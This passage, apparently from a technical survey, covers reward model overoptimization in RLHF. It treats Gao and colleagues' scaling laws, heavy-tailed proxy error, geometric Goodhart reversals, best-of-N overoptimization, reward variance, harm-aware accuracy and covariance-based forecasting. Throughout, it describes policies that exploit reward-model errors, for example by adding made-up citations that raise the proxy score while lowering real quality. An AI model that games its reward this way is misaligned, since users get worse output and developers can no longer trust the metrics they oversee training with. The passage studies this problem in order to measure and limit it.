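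### The experiment that measured the decline

Asking people to judge outputs at every stage of training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They treated its scores as the gold reward and used them to label the better output in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each one, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty.

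Gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

For best-of-N, the change in gold reward is R = αd − βd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The curve's slope is α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

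For best-of-N, α is the slope at the start. If proxy and gold reward were jointly normal, the earlier formula for the gain, ρσ_Y√(2D_KL), would make α equal to √2 times the correlation, with gold reward measured in standard deviations. A reward model with 75% accuracy would then have an α of 1. That formula contains no β, so accuracy would give no information about the term that causes the decline. This link between accuracy and α is an inference, but it shows how two reward models could look alike in a test and behave differently later. Both of the reward models below have an α of 1:

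| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain with β = 0.2 | Gain with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The gains differ by only 0.06 under best-of-4 but by 1.0 under best-of-60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak gain is 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. The curve then falls more gently than the best-of-N curve, returning to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. A policy whose gold reward peaked at 10 nats would therefore lose the whole gain by 74 nats under the reinforcement learning curve and by 40 nats under the best-of-N curve.

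The best-of-N curve deserves more trust than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning form after trying several others that fitted or extrapolated worse. That form has an infinite slope at d = 0, which they acknowledge can't be right, so its α isn't the starting slope.

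These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's.

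### The effect of larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models reached higher gold rewards before the decline. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size, and only β fell as size increased. At 1 nat, log d is zero, so with α fixed the formula gives every reward model the same gain, and larger ones have an advantage only beyond that point.

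More training data for the reward model also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models were hardly better than chance, and repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

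Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their suspicion that reward models with the same held-out loss hold up equally well under optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. The evidence came from best-of-1,000 sampling (a divergence of almost 6 nats). All their reward models had the same architecture and learned from the same gold reward, so they probably had similar kinds of error. Test results were a much poorer guide for the reward models that Malik and colleagues compared, which came from different lineages and different data.

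A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

### Why KL divergence can't compare the two methods

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same loss of quality. All of best-of-N's divergence comes from choosing outputs by their scores. Training can also change things that don't affect the score, such as a preference between two synonyms, and these changes add to the divergence without raising either reward. A small, targeted change can instead alter behavior greatly while adding little KL divergence.

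Under PPO, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while under best-of-N it grows roughly with the logarithm of N. The two methods would give similar results at the same divergence if training reached the ideal KL-penalized policy, but PPO evidently moves away from the initial policy less directly. If best-of-N starts to fail at 6 nats, a developer therefore can't conclude that PPO will fail at the same divergence.

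Proxy reward is a better scale than KL divergence for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards, but its gold reward peaked higher.

In these experiments, adding a KL penalty made training converge earlier but did not increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so its effect was similar to stopping training sooner. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

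### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The basic shape has held up, but the exact formulas are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-N form, fitted about as well, so these results don't establish that the formula needs a logarithm. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold reward against KL divergence for policies and judges of several sizes, but doesn't fit a formula to the results.

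Newer evidence also makes a universal KL limit less plausible. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models of three sizes with a method that rewards randomness in the policy instead of closeness to the starting policy. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models did not collapse immediately. With an ordinary KL penalty, the largest model stayed stable but changed little. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be too loose or needlessly strict for another.

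Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled the main gap in the original work, which had found no clean rule for the amount of data. In a simplified model with normal rewards, they prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs that suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the limit is the gain from a perfect reward model in the jointly normal case. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. The best of those outputs is above average by only a limited amount, and the comparisons provide no information about the rest.

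According to this result, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that each proxy reached grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57.1%. The slow growth is therefore well established, but the square root of log M is hard to distinguish from log M, especially when some labels are wrong.

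They imitated reinforcement learning without training a policy. Both this method and best-of-N chose from the same 8,192 outputs per prompt, which caps the divergence from the starting policy at log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, and excludes any output that policy didn't produce. So the results extend the best-of-N curve more than the reinforcement learning one.

In their proof, an ideal proxy avoids a reversal by scoring each output at its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about an output, it gets the average score, so there is no reason to pick it. Within the theoretical model, optimizing this proxy harder can make the gain level off but can't make it fall. A real reward model instead extrapolates to unfamiliar outputs and may score some of them very highly.

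Retraining the reward model reduces this problem. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k stages would add βd log k to its gold reward if each retrained reward model had the same α and β as the first and the distances d simply added up. The second stage would add 0.69βd, but the fourth only 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreased with each round but never disappeared, and that the improvement leveled off after three rounds.

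### When errors have heavy tails

Random error alone can also eliminate a gain if extreme errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth and stock-market returns often have heavy tails, unlike heights.

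Suppose quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares normal error of the same size with heavy-tailed error from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom:

| Proxy reward | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With normal error, the most likely way to get a score of 10 is 5 points of quality and 5 of error. This is about 70 billion times as likely as average quality with 10 points of error, because each additional point of either is much rarer than the one before. With heavy-tailed error, average quality with 10 points of error is about 20,000 times as likely as an even split, so the highest-scoring outputs are the ones with the largest errors.

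Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both patterns, assuming that quality and error are independent. As the minimum proxy score for keeping an output rises without limit, the average quality of the kept outputs also grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no ceiling. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, average quality returns to its level before selection. It can't end up lower, because with independent error a better output is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

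A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the starting policy gives some nonsensical output with probability one in a billion, and the reward model scores it 1,000 standard deviations above average. A policy that gives this output 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats, yet its average proxy reward is 10 standard deviations higher. If the scores were normally distributed, the same increase would take 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When quality is light-tailed, such a policy is practically no better than the original.

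Training may not find such a policy, and current reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by 0.02. A better search might still find a sequence that training could exploit more easily.

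If heavy tails didn't cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, the cause may be that error and quality aren't independent, as Kwa and colleagues suggest. This is also the main objection to the reassuring half of their theory. A reward model's errors depend on the content of an output, which also affects the output's quality. In the earlier example of proxy A, made-up citations raised the score and lowered the quality, so gold reward could fall below its starting level.

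Even mild dependence between error and quality can eliminate the gain from strong optimization. In a counterexample from the paper, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose quality is within 1 point of average, and the reward model scores all other outputs perfectly. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, and it makes fewer mistakes than a reward model with the same error everywhere. Yet its gain vanishes under extreme selection, because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large errors. If the error were the same size everywhere, quality would account for a fifth of any score on average, so strong selection would still improve quality.

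### Turning corners

A reversal can happen without any random error. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so any reward corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. The possible frequencies fill a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, because frequencies can't be negative and time spent on one action is not available for another.

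Suppose a tutor has up to 10 hours for a student and currently spends 2 on exam drills and 2 on explanations. The student's learning is worth 1 point per hour of drills and 2 per hour of explanations, but the school rewards the tutor with 2 points per hour of drills and 1 per hour of explanations.

| Stage | Drills (hours) | Explanations (hours) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
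| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All 10 hours in use | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While there are hours to spare, adding both drills and explanations raises the proxy fastest, and the student benefits. Once all 10 hours are in use, the proxy can rise only if drills replace explanations. The time limit changes which improvements are possible, even though the two rewards and the angle between their directions stay the same.

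Karwowski and colleagues show that a path of steepest improvement turns each time it meets a new face of the feasible region. After each turn the proxy rises more slowly, and gold reward may start to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small, and more likely with more optimization, because the path meets more faces. Language models have similar limits, since no output's probability can fall below zero and no feature can appear in more than 100% of outputs. Once every answer contains correct facts, for example, the proxy can rise only through other features.

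Karwowski and colleagues measured how often reversals happen in small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square. They picked a true reward at random and made ten proxies by blending it in different proportions with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting even tiny falls. That share depends on which environments and proxies the researchers chose, and it isn't an estimate for language models.

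### Best-of-N overoptimizes too

Best-of-N is vulnerable to a reward model's mistakes even though it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the damage that grows with N. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs. Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely, so the average squared error among the selected outputs is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.2 for best-of-16, 0.5 for best-of-100 and the entire scale for best-of-400.

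This is a worst case, which requires the mistakes to be concentrated on rare outputs with high scores. But Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow roughly with √N. More samples make it more likely that at least one is good, but this benefit shrinks as N grows, so the best N is neither very small nor very large. Their analysis suggests that the best N scales as ε^(−2/3), so halving the reward model's error, ε, would increase it by about 60%.

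They observed the pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With several policies, the share of correct answers rose and then fell as N increased, while the average proxy reward kept rising. They avoided the continued fall with a more cautious selection rule. Instead of always taking the top-scoring output, it selects each output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on GSM8K, and a different correction whose results kept improving as N increased.

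Khalaf and colleagues tested how little a proxy has to disagree with the gold reward before selecting on it lowers quality. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made a proxy that matched the gold reward exactly, except among the 5% of answers with the highest proxy scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. Fewer than 10% of random pairs include an answer from that top 5%, so the proxy must have ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly. Best-of-4 picks an answer from the top 5% 19% of the time, best-of-16 does so 56% of the time, and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time. With about 50 or more samples, a softer selection rule with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-N.

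They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to score 12,600 answers per prompt. With several of these models, answer quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger. Some gave higher scores to answers with lower gold reward from the start, so any selection made the answers worse.

Best-of-N with thousands of samples can overoptimize, while a short training run with a good reward model may not, so the choice of method alone doesn't determine whether gold reward falls. OpenAI found that best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. The methods differ in how strongly they can optimize the proxy and in which outputs they can reach. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that comparisons near the top of the ranking best predicted PPO results.

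## Reward variance as a rival explanation

Overoptimization takes time to develop, but accuracy can fail to predict the results of reinforcement learning as early as the first pass through the prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this early failure to how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs a policy is likely to produce, training is slow even when every ranking is right. If this were the main reason accuracy predicts gains under light selection but not under strong optimization, changes in the correlation between proxy and gold reward would matter much less.

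### Why small score differences slow training

Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over a policy's outputs to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs.

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that a policy has one logit for each complete output y. Reinforcement learning then changes that logit at a rate of

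$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average score. The change is small if the output is rare or its score is close to average. When all the common outputs score close to average, every logit changes slowly.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for language models in general. Let V be the starting reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a chosen amount is at least

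$$\frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

where C depends on that amount, the KL penalty, the maximum output length and how strongly the network's logits respond to its weights. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The same limit applies to gold reward, which can't change unless the policy does. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

This is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on reasoning about images and text, gives a bound in the other direction, showing that the expected improvement from an update is at least an amount that grows with the prompt's reward variance. But that improvement is in the training reward, which may be the wrong one.

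### Perfect accuracy with slow progress

An invented example shows how accuracy and speed can come apart. A policy gives four answers to a prompt, each 25% of the time, and two reward models score them:

| Gold reward | Score from proxy C | Score from proxy D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Proxy C ranks all six pairs correctly, and proxy D ranks only three correctly. But the covariance with gold reward is 0.0125 for C and 0.366 for D, so gold reward at first rises 29 times as fast under D. C does better under best-of-2, which raises the average gold reward from 2.5 to 3.125 with C but only to 2.625 with D, because D picks the worse answer whenever the pair doesn't include the best answer.

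Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which gold reward rises arbitrarily slowly. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair of outputs incorrectly but raises gold reward quickly, because it scores one good output much higher than all the others. With 1,000 possible outputs, this model's accuracy can be as low as 0.2%. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels, so no level of accuracy guarantees fast training. These results assume that the policy has a separate logit for each output.

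They also prove that perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N, because a perfectly accurate reward model picks the output with the highest gold reward from every set of N. The distances between scores don't matter, since best-of-N uses only their order. The proof doesn't cover comparisons between imperfect reward models.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often produces the excellent answer will learn quickly, while a policy that almost never does will get the same low score for nearly every output and hardly learn. So no single ranking of reward models by training speed can be right for every policy.

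### The training experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on example answers and used it as the starting policy. They used ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, to provide the gold reward. They then trained five reward models on preference pairs for the same prompts, with the policy's own answers replacing the original ones for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the prompts.

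They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the gold reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This preserved every ranking but almost erased the score differences on those prompts. They also trained a policy directly on the gold reward for comparison.

Before measuring variance, they scaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. Each variance below is therefore roughly the share of that model's total score variation that occurs between answers to the same prompt.

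| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of output, had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

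The contrast between 0.83 and −0.28 depends on the artificial sixth model, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs have a correlation of 0.999 (calculated from the table's unrounded values), so either one predicts any result almost as well as the other. The sixth model's construction resembles deleting half of the training prompts, so its slow progress is unsurprising. The experiment shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for a short run, but it doesn't show that variance is a better guide than on-policy accuracy among ordinary reward models.

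Four further versions of the experiment used the smaller Pythia-1B as the policy, and variance predicted the increase in gold reward less well in all of them:

| Version | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
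| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance was a much better predictor of the increase in proxy reward, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98. This fits the theory, which is mainly about how fast the policy can change.

Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on six policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest increase in proxy reward. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own outputs, and under RLOO it never produced the largest increase in gold reward. For one Llama policy, it raised proxy reward by 0.90 and gold reward by 0.27, while a reward model with slightly lower variance raised them by 0.74 and 0.32.

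The early advantage of high-variance proxies also didn't last. With longer training, policies trained on a proxy leveled off in gold reward sooner than policies trained on the gold reward itself, and their gold reward sometimes fell.

### Variance as selection intensity

In breeding, too, a trait can't respond to selection unless it varies. But a breeder who keeps the heaviest 25% of animals applies the same selection intensity whether their weights differ by grams or by kilograms. Best-of-N also selects by rank, so stretching or compressing the reward scale doesn't change which response it picks.

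Reinforcement learning responds to the differences themselves. For a small increase Δt in optimization pressure, the covariance rule gives a change in gold reward of

$$(\sigma_r\, \Delta t)\; \rho\; \sigma_g$$

where σ_r and σ_g are the standard deviations of proxy and gold reward. This has the same form as the best-of-N gain, iρσ_Y, with σ_rΔt as the selection intensity. A reward model with half the spread therefore selects half as strongly at each step. This link is an inference, but it makes reward variance look less like a rival to correlated response than like one of its terms. In best-of-N the developer sets the intensity by choosing N, which leaves the correlation as the only difference between reward models. In reinforcement learning, both the intensity and the correlation depend on the reward model, and accuracy measures only the correlation.

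Dividing scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, should give every reward model the same selection intensity. But it also enlarges differences unrelated to quality. Suppose each score is quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the standard deviation of quality across answers is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.05 on another, error makes up 4% of the score variance on the first and 80% on the second. GRPO gives the two prompts equal weight. The second prompt resembles a trait with low heritability, which responds little even to intense selection.

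*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves that after this division the random error in a prompt's update is at least inversely proportional to its reward variance, if other factors stay the same. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of outputs when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were free of error. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division, which it treats as a way to take smaller steps on prompts where the gradient changes quickly, and proves that it speeds up training under the paper's assumptions. The division therefore seems safest when a program can check the answers, and riskiest when a learned reward model gives them nearly equal scores.

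Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant doesn't fix the problem either. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and the trends stayed the same. They suggest that the multiplication amplifies noise along with the signal. Another likely reason is that they trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient and so cancels most of the effect of a constant multiplier.

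### When mediocre answers trap the policy

High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast training, because variance can collapse later. This happens when a policy gets stuck on half-right answers, as described earlier. In an example from Shang and colleagues, a policy gives the best answer (gold reward 1) 5% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 50% of the time, and one of three bad ones (−1) the rest of the time.

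The average gold reward is 0, so by the earlier formula the best answer's logit rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The mediocre answer's logit rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast. The best answer's probability falls at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, nearly all its outputs get the same reward and training stalls.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of −1. The average falls to −0.9, and only the best answer is above it. The best answer's probability therefore rises from the start, and the policy avoids the trap. The starting reward variance is 0.82 with the correct scores and 0.19 with the mistaken ones, so a developer who compared starting variances would choose the correct scores, even though the policy improves more slowly with them.

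Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If p is the best answer's starting probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the correct scores and at most as fast as 1/p with the mistaken ones. The guaranteed relative slowdown therefore grows only as the thirteenth root of 1/p, although the true slowdown could be larger.

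They sort reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets the highest score | harmful: the policy learns the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's starting average | benign, unless the answer is the best one |
| An answer the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | benign |
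| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | beneficial: the policy avoids stalling |

These categories come from a simplified setting with one prompt, and the trap depends on how the answers are related. If the mediocre and best answers share features, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and scoring the mediocre answer as bad could keep the policy from finding the best one.

Shang and colleagues looked for the trap in language models by asking Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb or including exactly 13 numbers. They gave either half the reward for each constraint or the full reward only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half rewards could lead the policy to learn only that one, though they worked for some other pairs of constraints. The all-or-nothing reward could lead the policy to learn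 both, but when responses rarely satisfied both constraints at the start, it learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts all of these errors equally. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt, since training would push the policy away from that answer anyway. Estimating the average means sampling some outputs from the policy, which takes far less compute than a training run.

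They trained each of four policies with RLOO against 13 reward models and measured both kinds of accuracy on 500 training prompts. The table gives Spearman correlations with the increase in gold reward, recalculated from the published results, and shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Policy | Correlation: ordinary | Correlation: harm-aware | Loss: ordinary | Loss: harm-aware |
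|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy improved the correlation for the two Llama policies and made little difference for the other two. The Qwen policy had no fine-tuning before this experiment, and its outputs probably scored so low that few rejected answers fell below their average, leaving almost no errors to discount. The drop in loss to 0% is fragile because, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, the best reward model beat the runner-up in harm-aware accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, or two prompts out of 500.

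Weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to produce its answers didn't consistently improve the predictions. Measuring accuracy on prompts from *RewardBench 2* instead of the training prompts made them considerably worse. Restricted range again partly explains the low correlations, since ordinary accuracy varied only from 78% to 86% across the 13 reward models.

A developer could not have predicted from either measure that internlm2-1.8b, a small reward model with an ordinary accuracy of 83%, would fail with the 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. Of the 13 reward models, it raised gold reward the most for the OLMo policy, but it lowered gold reward by 1.95 for the Llama policy, while the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT model that compared the Llama policy's answers from before and after this training chose the later ones less than 1% of the time. Yet for this policy,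 its harm-aware accuracy was higher than that of four reward models that worked well.

### Slow starts and late failures

Reward variance probably explains much of what accuracy doesn't in short runs, where a policy may not have time to learn from a reward model with closely spaced scores. It can't explain why gold reward falls below its starting level. Low variance can leave a policy near where it began, but gold reward falls only if the policy moves toward worse outputs. Once the covariance between proxy and gold reward is negative, a larger spread of scores makes gold reward fall faster.

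If two reward models differ only in the scale of their scores, exact exponential reweighting takes the policy through the same sequence of distributions under both, but at different speeds. Differences in gold reward at the same KL divergence must therefore come from something other than scale, such as different rankings or a different balance between prompts. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence, including the perfectly accurate model with low variance, which was slow.

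The results from Malik and colleagues are harder to attribute. They reported only the best checkpoint, which should have reduced the effect of training speed, but low variance could still have contributed to the poor results of the Llama-based reward models with a Tulu policy. They also tried a weaker KL penalty, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying every score by 1.54, but it didn't remove the shortfall. This is weak evidence against a simple lack of spread in the scores, because the change was modest and wouldn't help on prompts where the scores were mostly noise.

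Reward variance does not explain well the collapse that Lai and colleagues saw with RRM-32B. Every answer earned either +1 or −1, so the variance depended only on how often each reward occurred, not on how widely a judge spaced its scores. The reward also rose steadily, which shows that the policy was learning quickly enough.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports a similar late failure. Three of the reward models it compares gave similar results in best-of-N with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. Under PPO, gold reward quickly fell with two of the three, which the paper attributes to reward hacking.

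## Forecasting a reward model's behavior as pressure rises

The policy can still fail late in training in this way even when the reward model has good accuracy and high reward variance and gold reward rises early. Under the covariance rule, a more direct check is to measure how proxy and gold reward vary together on the policy's current outputs, and to repeat the measurement as training changes those outputs. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. Its forecasts of early effects were good, but some later effects came out in the opposite order.

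### The procedure

The steps below follow from the covariance rule, though combining them into one routine is an inference:

1. Sample several outputs per prompt from the current policy, and get a proxy reward and a gold reward for each.
2. For each prompt, compute the covariance of the two rewards and the variance of the proxy reward. Average both over the prompts.
3. Divide the average covariance by the average variance. The result, the slope, is the forecast gain in gold reward per point of proxy reward.
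4. Train to the next checkpoint, label new outputs, and divide the actual gold gain by the actual proxy gain.
5. Compare this realized ratio with the forecast, and measure the slope again before continuing.

The slope is the ratio of the two rewards' current rates of change, so it doesn't depend on the learning rate or the number of steps. The prompts should come from the training set. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword a growing share of their test prompts, accuracy predicted PPO results less and less well, while its predictions of best-of-N results worsened less.

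Developers who have comparisons instead of ratings can use the gap between the reward model's two scores in each pair. They count the gap as positive if the reward model agrees with the judge and negative otherwise, then average these values and divide by four. The result is how fast the policy's win rate against its current self will initially rise per unit of t. Accuracy uses the same data but counts every pair equally, regardless of the size of its gap.

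The forecast is exact for one simple kind of training, in which a developer keeps only the outputs that pass a yes-or-no proxy and trains the policy to imitate them perfectly. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the gold gain then equals the covariance divided by the share of outputs that passed. If 20% passed and the covariance is 0.06, the gain is 0.3.

### A run with six checkpoints

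Proxy A from the earlier example rewards ten good features and ten harmful ones that are rare at the start. The table shows what a developer using it would see under exponential reweighting, with a checkpoint each time t rises by 0.5. Each forecast is the slope at the previous checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | KL (nats) | Proxy gain since last | Gold gain since last | Forecast ratio | Realized ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
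| 1 | 0.3 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 0.88 | −0.31 | −0.16 | −0.35 |

Every forecast is too high because the slope keeps falling between checkpoints. The average of the slopes at the start and end of a step matches the realized ratio to within 0.02, but a developer knows the end slope only after taking the step.

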